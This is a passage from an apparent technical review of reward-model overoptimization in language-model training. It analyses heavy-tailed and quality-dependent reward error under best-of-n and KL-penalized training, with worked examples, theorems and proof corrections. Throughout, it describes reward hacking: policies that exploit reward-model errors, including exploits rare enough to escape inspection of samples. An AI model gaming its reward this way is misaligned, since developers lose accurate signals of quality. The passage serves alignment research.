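In the 0-or-1 example with β = 0.5 and a perfect reward model, the ideal policy gives good answers 88% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. Adding independent Gaussian error of standard deviation 1 to the reward leaves that rate unchanged but increases the KL divergence by 2 nats, because the policy also raises the error. If developers fixed the total KL divergence at 0.33 nats instead of fixing β, the policy trained with the noisy reward model would give good answers only 67% of the time.

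This argument holds only if E[e^(X/β)] is finite. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) states the corresponding condition on the whole reward when deriving the ideal policy. Gaussian error satisfies the condition for every β, but Laplace error with scale b satisfies it only when β is greater than b. At a smaller β, raising the mean error by c adds about c/b nats of KL divergence, which increases the penalty by about βc/b. This increase is less than c, so a policy can always improve its objective by moving further into the tail, and no ideal policy exists.

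In the 0-or-1 example with Laplace error of scale 1, the share of good answers approaches 73% as β falls towards 1. Best-of-n levels off at the same 73% because, in the limit Gui and colleagues derived, it also weights each output by e^(V/b).

Kwa and colleagues state in Theorem 4 that if V and X are light-tailed, V has no upper bound and the score has a continuous distribution, then the ideal policy's average quality goes to infinity as β goes to zero. The theorem omits the requirement that V and X be independent, which they state elsewhere in the paper. The tails must also be lighter than any exponential, because otherwise no ideal policy exists once β is small enough.

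The published proof has a gap. It splits the outputs at the median score and bounds the limit of average quality from below by an expression that includes half of that same limit. It then takes this half to be infinite, which is what it set out to prove. The factorization gives a complete proof. The KL divergence spent on quality is E[V]/β − log E[e^(V/β)], where E[V] is the ideal policy's average quality and the other expectation is over the base policy. A divergence can't be negative, so for any level c,

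E[V] ≥ β · log E[e^(V/β)] ≥ c + β · log P(V ≥ c).

As β goes to zero, the right-hand side approaches c. Because V has no upper bound, c can be any number, so average quality must eventually exceed every level.

### Very large errors with a maximum

A real language model has finitely many possible outputs. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that in this case exactly one ideal policy exists, whatever the scores. The infinite averages disappear, but very large errors can still use up nearly all of the KL divergence.

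For example, suppose the Pareto error is capped at 1,000, so that the top billionth of outputs all have an error of exactly 1,000. Suppose also that quality is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and independent of the error. With β = 10, the optimal policy puts about 97% of its probability on that top billionth. The KL divergence is about 20.7 nats, nearly all of it from the shift toward high-error outputs. Average quality still rises by 0.1, the same as with a perfect reward model, because E[e^(X/β)] is finite and the factorization holds.

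The result is very different if developers fix the KL divergence. Mroueh notes that the best policy within a KL budget has the same exponential form, with β set so that the policy uses the whole budget. For a budget of 1 nat, β is about 56. The average error is then about 60, and average quality rises by only 0.018, compared with 1.41 for a perfect reward model with the same budget.

Even when the error is independent of quality, the outcome depends on whether developers fix the KL penalty coefficient β or the KL divergence itself. In practice, they often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

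### Whether training would find these policies

Theorems 1 to 3 show that bad policies with high scores exist, but Kwa and colleagues did not claim that training would normally find them. Many other policies also score highly, and which one training reaches depends on how it proceeds. Under a fixed β, Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both go to infinity, which might allow quality to do so too.

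They were more worried about a cap or target on the KL divergence. Light-tailed quality can then rise only by a limited amount, and they thought it would probably end up near the baseline. Their argument uses a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how large the errors are when it does. Suppose ordinary quality contributes 10 to the average score, and exploits with an error of 100,000 on 1% of responses contribute 1,000. Exploiting a tenth less often would lower the average score by 100, while giving up all ordinary quality would lower it by only 10. If the policy must reduce KL divergence somewhere to make its exploits more extreme, it therefore loses less of its score by giving up quality than by exploiting less often.

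Kwa and colleagues also considered an objective that passes the average score through a bounded function, such as a sigmoid that never exceeds 1, and then subtracts the KL penalty. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can bring the sigmoid arbitrarily close to 1 while its KL divergence stays near zero. Any policy within 0.001 of the best achievable value must then have a KL divergence of at most 0.001/β, so its average quality is close to the baseline if quality is light-tailed. This happens because the sigmoid is applied to the average score. Bounding each output's score before averaging removes the heavy tail, and they say that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this kind of failure.

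Even when a fixed β allows the score to become very large, they expected that quality could suffer if it competes with error for limited resources. For instance, a response of limited length might have room for useful content or for whatever the reward model overrates, but not both.

The policies in the theorems are hard to find in practice because training algorithms usually learn from outputs that the current policy generates. In the Pareto example, the base policy produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs, and an error above 1,000,000 once in 10^18. Training would have to reach such outputs gradually, through less extreme ones with similar features, or the model would have to infer what the reward model overrates without ever receiving a score for it. If training did sample outputs with enormous scores, developers could spot them in the training records. Such outputs would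 be much harder to find by reading what the finished model produces, because a policy that exploits the reward model once in 100,000 responses looks like the base policy in almost any sample.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training on artificially heavy-tailed scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on a small reward model's scores, with a KL penalty at β = 1. A stronger reward model, kept out of training, served as the proxy for true quality. To make the tails heavier, they raised the absolute value of each training score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. With the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561.

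As the policy moved away from the base policy, the training score generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added heavy-tailed random noise to the scores instead of raising them to a power.

Training with a KL penalty can thus fail badly on heavy-tailed scores. However, the collapse came as KL divergence grew, whereas the policies in Theorem 3 have almost no KL divergence. The powers also preserve the order of the scores but make the gaps between high scores far larger. Since β stays at 1, the penalty then restrains the policy much less. Part of the collapse may therefore come from harder optimization against errors the small reward model already had, and those errors may well depend on quality.

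## Error that depends on quality

When light-tailed error is independent of quality, harder selection makes average quality rise or level off. If the error depends on quality, harder selection can lower average quality far below the baseline, even when the error is Gaussian. Not every kind of dependence does this, and a linear correlation, the most familiar kind, cannot make average quality rise and then fall.

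### Jointly Gaussian quality and error

Majka and El-Mhamdi let V and X be jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The average quality of outputs with score s is then

E[V | U = s] = (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · s.

For a high threshold t, they proved that the average quality of the outputs that pass is close to the same multiple of t. Their theorem assumes that quality varies more than error (a > b), which makes the slope positive because the covariance c can't be lower than −√(ab), which is above −a. If error varies more than quality, the slope can be negative. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so expected quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point of score.

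The slope is the same at every score, so average quality either rises or falls across the whole range of scores. In the negative example, the score and quality have a correlation of −0.35 before any optimization, which developers would notice in an ordinary test of the reward model. The same is true of KL-penalized training, where the ideal policy changes average quality by (a + c)/β, which has the same sign at every β. Covariance alone therefore can't explain why optimizing for a reward model would first raise average quality and then lower it.

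Positive covariance can increase the gain from best-of-n even when it lowers the slope. If quality varies more than error, positive covariance lowers the slope because error accounts for more of each high score. But it also spreads the scores out, so best-of-n reaches higher scores with the same n. The gain from a given n is proportional to (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c). With a = 1 and b = 0.25, raising c from 0 to 0.25 lowers the slope from 0.80 to 0.71 but increases the gain by about 6%.

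Majka and El-Mhamdi also showed that the correlation between score and quality among outputs above the threshold t shrinks roughly as

(a + c)·√(a + b + 2c) / (t·√(ab − c²)).

As with independent Gaussian error, the correlation between score and quality among the highest-scoring outputs tends to zero as the score threshold rises, even though their average quality grows without limit. This is true for any covariance between quality and error short of a perfect correlation, and has been called the benign form of Goodhart's law. For example, if quality has variance a = 1, error has variance b = 0.25 and their covariance is c = 0, the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.89. About one output in 32,000 scores more than four standard deviations above average. Among these outputs the correlation is only 0.40, but their average quality is 3.8 standard deviations above the baseline.

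### Noisier scores for bad answers

Quality can rise and then fall if the spread of the error changes with quality. In the earlier example, half the answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = 0). If the error is Gaussian with mean zero for both kinds, with standard deviation 1 for good answers and σ for bad ones, then the reward model is unbiased at both levels of quality, and error and quality are uncorrelated.

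| Score | Chance of a good answer, σ = 1 | σ = 1.2 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.02 |

To score 6, a good answer needs an error of 5, which is five of its standard deviations. A bad answer needs an error of 6, but with σ = 1.5 that is only four of its standard deviations, which makes it far more likely.

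With σ = 1.5, best-of-n does best at n = 5, where it selects a good answer about 65% of the time. This rate falls to about 50%, the baseline, at n = 64 and to about 21% at n = 1,000, and it continues towards zero as n grows.

When error depends on quality, the quality of the selected answers can fall below the baseline. At a threshold of 4, with σ = 1.5, 0.13% of good answers pass and 0.38% of bad ones do, so only 26% of the selected answers are good. This could not happen under independence, because a good answer was always at least as likely to pass a threshold as a bad one.

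### Why the noisiest quality level wins

Gui and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which they call "scale beats shift". They assume that quality lies in a bounded range and that the error at quality v is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that changes continuously with v. If σ(v) is largest at a single quality level, the average quality of outputs with score s approaches that level as s rises, and so does the average quality of the best-of-n output as n grows. If that level is below the baseline, selection eventually does worse than picking at random.

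The reason is visible in the log-likelihood of a score s at quality v:

−s²/(2σ²(v)) + s·v/σ²(v) − v²/(2σ²(v)) − log σ(v), plus a constant.

For large s, the first term matters most, and it depends on v only through the spread. The second term depends on v directly but grows in proportion to s rather than s². If the spread is the same at every quality level, so is the first term, and the second term favours the best outputs, as it did under independence. Otherwise, the first term determines which outputs are favoured.

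To test this, Gui and colleagues reused the uniform quality distribution (from −√3 to √3, with mean 0), the six correlations and the range of n (up to 512) from their simulations of independent error. The error was now Gaussian, with a standard deviation about 7.4 times as large at one end of the quality range as at the other.

When the best outputs had the noisiest scores, average quality was highest at n = 512 at all six correlations. When the worst outputs had the noisiest scores, average quality rose and then clearly fell at four of the six. As the correlation increased from 0.5 to 0.8, the peak moved from n = 4 to n = 6, then 12, then 32, and the drop by n = 512 shrank from 1.94 to 0.60. Since no output has a quality above √3, or 1.73, a drop of 1.94 means that best-of-512 was worse than a random choice. At correlations of 0.9 and 0.95, quality did not visibly fall up to n = 512, although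 the theorem implies that it must eventually.

The dependent Gaussian error lowered quality much more than independent heavy-tailed error did in the same kind of simulation. At a correlation of 0.5, even the heaviest-tailed independent error tested lowered quality by only half a standard deviation from its peak. Ordinary accuracy was also a poor warning sign of the decline. At a correlation of 0.8, quality fell even though the reward model ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

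Noise that grows with the absolute value of quality is not enough to make quality fall. Gui and colleagues also simulated scores of the form V(1 + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise, so the spread is proportional to |V|. With a symmetric range of quality, the best and worst outputs have equally noisy scores. The first term of the log-likelihood is then equal for both, but the second is larger for the best outputs, and quality kept rising in the simulation. If the worst possible output were further from zero than the best, the first term would be larger for the worst output, and best-of-n would tend to that output.

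For answers that are either good or bad, the rule does not require Gaussian error. Let p₁(s) and p₀(s) be the densities of the scores of good and bad answers. The log-odds that an answer with score s is good equal the baseline log-odds plus log(p₁(s)/p₀(s)). As s increases, if this ratio tends to infinity, the top answers are all good; if it tends to 1, the share of good answers among them returns to the baseline; if it tends to zero, they are all bad. The limit depends first on the shapes of the tails, then on their spreads, and last on the means. For example, if good answers have Gaussian errors and bad answers have Laplace errors, the top-scored answers are eventually all bad, even if the Laplace errors have the smaller variance.

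### The same failure under a KL penalty

A KL penalty does not prevent this. Under independence, the ideal policy's distribution of quality at a given β was the same as with a perfect reward model. When the spread of a Gaussian error depends on quality, the average of e^(X/β) at quality v is e^(σ²(v)/(2β²)), so the ideal policy multiplies the probability of quality v by a factor proportional to

e^(v/β + σ²(v)/(2β²)).

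As β falls, the second term in the exponent grows faster than the first, so the policy moves towards the quality level with the noisiest scores. In the 0-or-1 example with σ = 1.5, the odds of a good answer become e^(1/β − 0.625/β²).

| β | Share of good answers | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 60% | 0.50 |
| 0.625 | 50% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 3.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.2% | 18.7 |

The best β is 1.25. At β = 0.5, the share of good answers is 38% when error depends on quality, compared with 88% under independent Gaussian error. The difference comes entirely from making bad answers' scores 50% noisier.

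Policies that exploit heavy-tailed error can do serious damage with almost no KL divergence. This one cannot, because the score is light-tailed and a small KL divergence therefore allows only a small change in average quality. A sufficiently strict KL penalty limits both the harm and the benefit.

### The contest between correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues apply their contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one to this case as well.

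A second draw changes the chance of success only when one of the two answers is correct and the other is not, so accuracy rises from n = 1 to n = 2 exactly when a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time. With Gaussian scores, this happens exactly when correct answers have the higher mean score. At large n, accuracy depends on whether correct or incorrect answers have the larger spread in scores. The comparisons of means and spreads together give four phases.

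| | Correct answers have the higher mean | Incorrect answers have the higher mean |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers have the wider spread** | Accuracy improves towards 100% | Accuracy falls at first, then improves towards 100% |
| **Incorrect answers have the wider spread** | Accuracy improves at first, then falls towards zero | Accuracy falls towards zero |

Yano and colleagues call the lower-left phase "reward hacking." If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean wins in the long run. Their simulations with Gaussian scores reproduced all four phases.

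To estimate when the fall begins, they use the fact that the largest of n Gaussian draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. With subscripts c for correct and w for incorrect answers, the two maxima are equal when

μ_c + σ_c·√(2 log n) = μ_w + σ_w·√(2 log n),

which gives the turnover

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

The value of n* is extremely sensitive to the difference in spreads. When the means are 1 apart, n* is about 7 for spreads of 1 and 1.5, but about 270,000 for spreads of 1 and 1.2.

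Yano and colleagues describe the turnover as a leading-order estimate of the best n, and it agreed well with the best n in their simulations. In the 0-or-1 example, it agrees well in one case and very poorly in the other.

| Spreads | Turnover formula | Actual best n | Share of good answers at the best n | Share at the formula's n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.5 | 7 | 5 | 65% | 64% |
| 1 and 1.2 | 270,000 | about 100 | 78% | 62% |

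The formula estimates when the best-scoring incorrect answer typically scores as high as the best-scoring correct one. Accuracy starts to fall earlier, once each new top-scoring answer is usually less likely to be correct than the one it replaces. With spreads of 1 and 1.2, answers become less likely to be correct as their scores rise above about 3.3, and fewer than 150 draws are usually enough to find one above that score. Accuracy then declines slowly, so someone who relied on the formula would lose 16 percentage points of accuracy but would still be above the baseline.

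### Tests on real reward-model scores

Yano and colleagues then looked for this pattern in real scores. They used six reward models to score a public dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model. They published the average and variance of the scores for three sets of mathematics responses. Correct answers had the higher average in all 18 combinations of reward model and response set, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. Of the individual problems, 71% met both conditions for an eventual fall.

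Those conditions concern very large n and don't show that accuracy falls at any n that developers would use. Putting the published averages into the turnover formula gives n of about 4 for the reward model RAMO on answers to competition mathematics problems from Llama 3 8B, a small language model made by Meta. For another reward model, on answers from the weaker model Pythia 12B, the two variances are 2.3 and 2.5, and the formula gives n of more than 10^40. These figures are rough because means and spreads differ between problems and the formula can be far off, but they show that knowing which variance is larger is of little use without knowing how much larger it is.

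Variance also measures spread in both directions, but best-of-n selects only the highest-scoring answer. In 12 of the 18 combinations, the scores of incorrect answers had the longer tail on the low side, so some of their extra variance came from answers the reward model rightly scored very low. Because a Gaussian is symmetric, that variance also raises the chance of very high scores in a Gaussian model.

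The accuracy results are consistent with this caution. With a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork series, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. On the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, it fell from 15.8% to 3.7%. Because the researchers selected those problems for showing reward hacking, the drop is evidence that accuracy can fall severely on some problems, but not of how common such falls are. For the other three reward models with published figures of this kind, overall accuracy also rose while accuracy on the selected problems fell.

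Their evidence supports the parts of the quality-dependent explanation more strongly than it supports a general collapse. Real reward models' scores often vary more for incorrect answers than for correct ones, which can ruin selection on particular problems even when selection still helps on average.

### Unbiased error with unbounded quality

Quality had a maximum in these examples, but Kwa and colleagues give a short counterexample in which quality has no upper limit and an unbiased, light-tailed error is still not enough. Quality V follows a standard normal distribution. If V is between −1 and 1, the error X is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 4. Otherwise X = 0, so the reward model scores very good and very bad outputs without error.

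They state that E[V | U ≥ t] tends to 0 as the threshold t rises. The correct limit is 1. Outputs with V above 1 pass only if their quality is at least t, which has a probability of roughly e^(−t²/2). Outputs with V between −1 and 1 can pass through error, with a probability of roughly e^(−t²/8), and so make up almost all of the selected outputs at high t. Within that group, an output of quality v needs an error of at least t − v. Since

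(t − v)²/8 = t²/8 − tv/4 + v²/8,

selection weights quality v by about e^(tv/4). As t rises, this weight concentrates the selected outputs at the upper end of the noisy range, v = 1.

| Threshold t | Average quality of selected outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.96 |

Quality falls and then recovers as the threshold rises. The recovery follows from the log-likelihood above. All quality levels between −1 and 1 have equally noisy scores, so the highest of them is the most likely at high thresholds.

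The mistake doesn't affect the purpose of the example. If the error were independent of quality, with variance 4 throughout, average quality would grow without limit, by about 0.2 for each one-point increase in the threshold. In the example, average quality never rises much, even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed at every level of quality.

The example also shows why Kwa and colleagues' theorem on KL-penalized training needs independence. It meets all the conditions in the theorem's statement, but the ideal policy's average quality tends to 1 as β goes to zero, not to infinity as the theorem would imply. This is because the noise multiplies the weight of outputs with quality between −1 and 1 by e^(2/β²), while the total weight of all other outputs grows only as about e^(1/(2β²)).

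### Trade-offs between measured and unmeasured features

Error can depend on quality even without noise. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a policy optimized for high error may produce features that are themselves undesirable, and they cite a model of limited resources from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In that model, people value several features of the world, a fixed budget limits how much of them is possible in total, and the proxy includes only some of them. Once the budget is fully used, raising the measured features further takes resources from the unmeasured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out the conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete proxy eventually makes overall utility arbitrarily low.

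A small example shows how this produces overoptimization. Suppose each response devotes a share m of its effort to a feature that the reward model measures and the remaining 1 − m to one that it misses. Both features matter equally and have diminishing returns:

V = log m + log(1 − m), U = log m.

The error is then X = U − V = −log(1 − m). Quality is highest at m = 0.5. Suppose the base policy usually neglects the measured feature, so that m has density 3(1 − m)² and mean 0.25. Moving effort to the measured feature then improves quality at first.

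| n | Average quality under best-of-n |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2.17 |
| 7 | −1.51 |
| 100 | −1.95 |
| 1,000 | −2.59 |

Quality peaks at n = 7, is below the baseline by n = 1,000, and keeps falling without limit, roughly as −(log n)/3. As m approaches 1, tiny gains in score come with large losses in quality. Raising m from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the score by less than 0.01 but lowers quality by about 2.3, because it removes nine-tenths of the effort left for the unmeasured feature.

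The reward model measures its own feature perfectly, and its score correlates with quality at 0.97 across the base policy's responses. The error follows an exponential distribution with scale 1/3, so it is light-tailed. If an error with that distribution were independent of quality, best-of-n could not have fallen below the baseline.

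## When the two explanations overlap

An error can both depend on quality and have a heavy tail, because these are separate properties. An error with both can behave in ways one would not expect from either property alone.

Suppose the errors in the 0-or-1 example follow a Student-t distribution with ν degrees of freedom, but are 1.5 times as large for bad answers. As the score rises, the ratio of bad answers to good ones approaches 1.5^ν, so the share of good answers approaches 1/(1 + 1.5^ν).

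| Error | Limit if both kinds of answer have equal errors | Limit if bad answers' errors are 1.5 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 2 degrees of freedom | 50% | 31% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 50% | 23% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% | 1.7% |
| Gaussian | 100% | 0% |

Heavy-tailed errors are worse than Gaussian errors when errors are independent of quality, but better when bad answers have a larger error spread. The larger spread multiplies the chance of a huge power-law error only by a constant, whereas for Gaussian errors that factor grows without limit as the size of the error increases.

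### Exponential quality and Pareto error

Majka and El-Mhamdi found a similar reversal in their second case, where large errors accompany low quality. Quality V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the baseline is 1 and the minimum is 0. With the smallest possible error set to 1, an output of quality v has an error above x with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = e^(−v(x^k − 1)), for x ≥ 1.

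This probability falls more slowly at lower quality. Averaging over all quality levels gives P(X > x) = x^−k, a Pareto distribution with exponent k.

Among outputs with errors above x, the density of quality is proportional to e^(−v) · e^(−v(x^k − 1)) = e^(−v·x^k). This is an exponential distribution with mean x^−k, so average quality falls towards zero as x grows. Nearly all of a very high score is error, and Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that the average quality of outputs scoring above t is close to t^−k for large t. They call this the strong form of Goodhart's law, which in their definition requires quality to fall to its minimum.

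| Threshold t | Share kept, k = 2 | Average quality, k = 2 | Share kept, k = 3 | Average quality, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.7% | 1.82 | 7.1% | 3.02 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.14 | 0.11% | 1.13 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.0025 | 0.013% | 0.0010 |
| 40 | 0.063% | 0.0006 | 0.0016% | 0.00002 |

A larger k means a lighter tail, which gives lower quality at high thresholds. By contrast, with independent power-law error and bounded quality, Gui and colleagues showed that average quality at a high score s exceeds the baseline by about (k + 1)·Var(V)/s, so a lighter tail preserves more of the gain.

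The reversal in the exponential–Pareto case holds only at equal, very high thresholds. Below a threshold of about 18, quality is higher with k = 3 than with k = 2. A given threshold also keeps far fewer outputs when the tail is lighter. A threshold of 40 keeps one output in 1,600 if k = 2 and one in 64,000 if k = 3. In the limit, average quality equals the share of outputs kept, whatever k is. With best-of-n, average quality eventually falls as 2/n for every k, so a lighter tail only delays the collapse.

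The collapse itself depends on how Majka and El-Mhamdi paired errors with quality. Keep the same two distributions, with k = 2, and select the top 0.25% of outputs:

- If large errors accompany low quality, as in their case, average quality is 0.0025, and it tends to zero under harder selection.
- If error and quality are independent, it is about 1.1, and it returns to the baseline of 1.
- If the largest errors always accompany the best outputs, it is about 7, and it rises without limit.

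One argument covers all such pairings when quality lies between 0 and some maximum m and the pooled error has a power-law tail. Every output with an error above t passes the threshold t, and no output with an error below t − m does. At high t, errors above t − m are barely more common than errors above t, so the selected outputs are nearly the same as the outputs with errors above t. Their average quality therefore tends to the average quality of outputs with extreme errors, if that average has a limit. If error is independent of quality, outputs with extreme errors are a random sample with respect to quality, so average quality returns to the baseline.

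### When quality and error are both heavy-tailed

The argument above requires quality to be bounded. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader asked Kwa what happens to expected quality if quality and error are both heavy-tailed. Kwa replied that "it could be anything", because KL divergence barely restricts the average of a heavy-tailed variable. Even at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, expected quality could stay finite while expected error went to infinity, or the reverse. Both could also go to infinity, or quality could go to infinity while error went to minus infinity.

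Two policies can have the same KL divergence from the base policy and both score far above it, even though one raises average quality and the other lowers it. For example, let the error X have the Pareto distribution P(X > t) = t^−3, and let quality V be independent of X, with P(V > t) = P(V < −t) = ½t^−3, both for t ≥ 1. Suppose a policy moves 1% of its probability to outputs with V below −1,000 and X above 3,000. Its average score rises by 30 and its average quality falls by 15, with a KL divergence of 0.40 nats. If the 1% moves instead to outputs with V above 1,000 and X above 3,000, the KL divergence is the same but average quality rises by 15.

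Quality and error are independent in this example, so independence alone doesn't determine the outcome either. Independence protects quality only when selection reweights outputs by a factor that never decreases with the score, as thresholds and best-of-n do. Kwa similarly argued that any conclusion requires both a joint distribution of quality and error and a model of selection other than a KL penalty or limit. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an earlier presentation of the result in Theorem 5, implies that with independence and a threshold, whichever variable has the heavier tail goes to infinity and the other returns to its average, unless the tails are very similar. Kwa considered the independence assumption unrealistic but saw no obvious way to weaken it.

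The reader concluded that "we can predict effectively nothing without independence", and that almost any real outcome would therefore fit the theory. Kwa still expected error to have the heavier tail, for two reasons. Reward hacking in reinforcement learning often produces very high scores, and most real-world metrics work only because people notice failures and correct them. If error does have the heavier tail, the result would depend mostly on how good the outputs with extreme errors are, and Kwa doubted that they would be good. Kwa allowed that errors might be smaller than quality if the reward model was as capable as the policy and developers kept updating it.

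The shape of the joint distribution can matter as much as the tails. The post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers independent quality and error with densities that fall as e^(−√|x|). A very high score is then almost entirely quality or almost entirely error, and the two cases are equally likely. If quality has the same shape of distribution but half the scale, error accounts for nearly every extreme score, and average quality at those scores returns to the baseline. A commenter suggested considering elliptical distributions, whose contours of equal probability are ellipses. For example, a joint density proportional to e^(−(x² + 4v²)^(1/4)), where x is error and v is quality, has almost the same tails. Quality and error are uncorrelated under this density, but they are dependent, since extreme values of one tend to come with extreme values of the other. Average quality at a given score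 is then exactly one-fifth of that score, so it rises without limit as the score increases.

In the same comments, one of the post's authors expected similar theorems to hold under much weaker assumptions, perhaps that the error is light-tailed at each level of quality. The example with noise only between V = −1 and V = 1 later showed that this condition isn't enough, even if the error is also unbiased. Another commenter wanted any assumption that replaced independence to be accompanied by an explanation of when it would hold in practice.

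### Changing the scale of the score

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing transformation to them doesn't change which response it selects. But the transformation can change the tail of the error distribution and whether the error depends on quality.

In the 0-or-1 example with independent Student-t error and 3 degrees of freedom, we can replace each positive score U by log(1 + U) and each negative score U by −log(1 − U). For large t, the probability of a score above t was proportional to t^−3 and now falls exponentially, so the new error, the new score minus V, is light-tailed. The new error also depends on quality, because bad answers are about 20 times (e³) as likely as good ones to have an error above any given high level. This difference exactly offsets the extra point that good answers get for their quality.

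Best-of-n still peaks at n = 11 and then falls back to the baseline. For best-of-n, the cause can be described equally correctly as independent heavy-tailed error on the original scale or as light-tailed, quality-dependent error on the new scale.

If error is independent of quality on even one increasing scale of score and quality, best-of-n can't select worse outputs than a random choice. Best-of-n does select worse outputs when errors are Gaussian with a larger spread for bad answers, so in that case error depends on quality on every such scale.

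KL-penalized training depends on the scale of the scores because it weights outputs by e^(U/β). No ideal policy exists at any β for the original Student-t scores, but one exists for the transformed scores whenever β exceeds 1/3. Developers can use this dependence by clipping or reshaping rewards.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the difference is easy to calculate. The base policy has three outputs.

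| Output | Base probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The baseline average quality is 0.743, and the correlation between score and quality is 0.88. Best-of-n raises average quality to 0.84 at n = 4, but by n = 19 average quality is below the baseline, because C appears in more samples as n grows. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, average quality is 0.82. Raising C's score from 0.64 to 0.94 has no effect on best-of-n, because the ranking stays the same, but it lowers average quality under the KL penalty to 0.64, below the baseline.

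### What sets the scale

Preference data determine the scale of the score only through an assumed link function, which converts a difference in scores into a probability of winning a comparison. The Bradley–Terry–Luce model uses the logistic function, but a cumulative Gaussian is also possible. Suppose each response's score comes from its win rate against one reference response. A win rate of 99.9% gives a score of 6.9 with the logistic function and 3.1 with a standard Gaussian. At high win rates, the logistic score is roughly half the square of the Gaussian one, so an exponential tail on the Gaussian scale becomes a heavy tail on the logistic scale.

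Comparisons among several responses can in principle show which link fits better, but the two links predict nearly the same results for ordinary comparisons. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the logistic link implies that A beats C 88% of the time, and the Gaussian link implies 89%. Across ten such steps, the weaker response would win about 1 in 22,000 comparisons under the logistic link and 1 in 3 billion under the Gaussian link. Measuring rates that low would take a great many comparisons, and errors from careless annotation would far outnumber the real upsets.

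Comparisons within prompts also determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant. Adding 50 to every score on one prompt doesn't change the fit to the data, the responses that best-of-n selects, or the ideal KL-penalized policy. But if these constants vary widely across prompts, the pooled errors can have a heavy tail, and if hard prompts get larger constants, the pooled error also depends on quality. Researchers studying how error affects selection among answers to a prompt should therefore measure it within prompts.

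The error U − V also depends on the units of V. If answers are either right or wrong, we can set V for each group to that group's average score. The error then averages zero in both groups, but it is independent of quality only if the two score distributions are identical except for a shift. When Thomas and Kwa published their theorem, they acknowledged that score and quality might be the natural quantities and their difference an artificial one, though they thought splitting the score into quality and error was reasonable.

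### Bounded scores

Overoptimization can happen even when scores are bounded, as in the three-output example. But a real language model's errors can't be strictly heavy-tailed, so "heavy-tailed" can only describe their distribution over the range of scores that optimization reaches.

For Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, the heavy tail starts to matter where the hazard slope peaks, at √ν times the scale of the error. From this, Gui and colleagues estimate the best n as 1/P(T > √ν), where T is a standard Student-t variable. The estimate works best when the range of quality is small relative to the error. For 1, 3 and 5 degrees of freedom, it gives about 4, 11 and 26. Exact calculations in the 0-or-1 example gave 5 for 1 degree of freedom, 11 for 3, and 22 to 24 for 5, depending on the size of the errors.

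The same formula gives about 200 for 10 degrees of freedom and 300,000 for 30. This fits the earlier simulations up to n = 512, in which 10 degrees of freedom was borderline and 30 looked Gaussian. An error distribution capped well beyond the scores that best-of-n reaches would give nearly the same results as an uncapped one.

A bounded score also doesn't guarantee a bounded error. Kwa and colleagues note that a score can be light-tailed while quality and error are both heavy-tailed, though they consider this unusual. This happens, for example, when scores are bounded and quality has heavy tails in both directions. If a disastrous output has quality −1,000,000 and a score of 0.5, its error is about a million. Its score is ordinary, so selection doesn't favour it. An enormous error affects selection only if it produces a high score. Best-of-Tails, a selection method, uses the tail of the scores,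 which is different from the tail of the errors.

### Rare errors

Suppose one output in 100,000 triggers a fault that scores it above any normal output. A sample of 1,000 outputs contains such an output about 1% of the time, and a sample of 100,000 does so 63% of the time. As n grows, the share of good answers from best-of-n eventually returns to the baseline (50% in the 0-or-1 example) if the fault affects good and bad answers equally, but falls to zero if it affects only bad answers. At n = 1,000, the share of good answers differs by only half a percentage point between the two cases.

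Gui and colleagues also gave a more general bound on the effect of rare errors. If two reward models rank outputs so that average quality is the same at every rank except in the top share δ, their best-of-n results differ by at most nδ times the range of quality. The difference can become large only when n approaches 1/δ. They also showed that for any measured curve, however far it extends, another reward model could produce a curve that matches it as closely as desired and still returns to the baseline at larger n.

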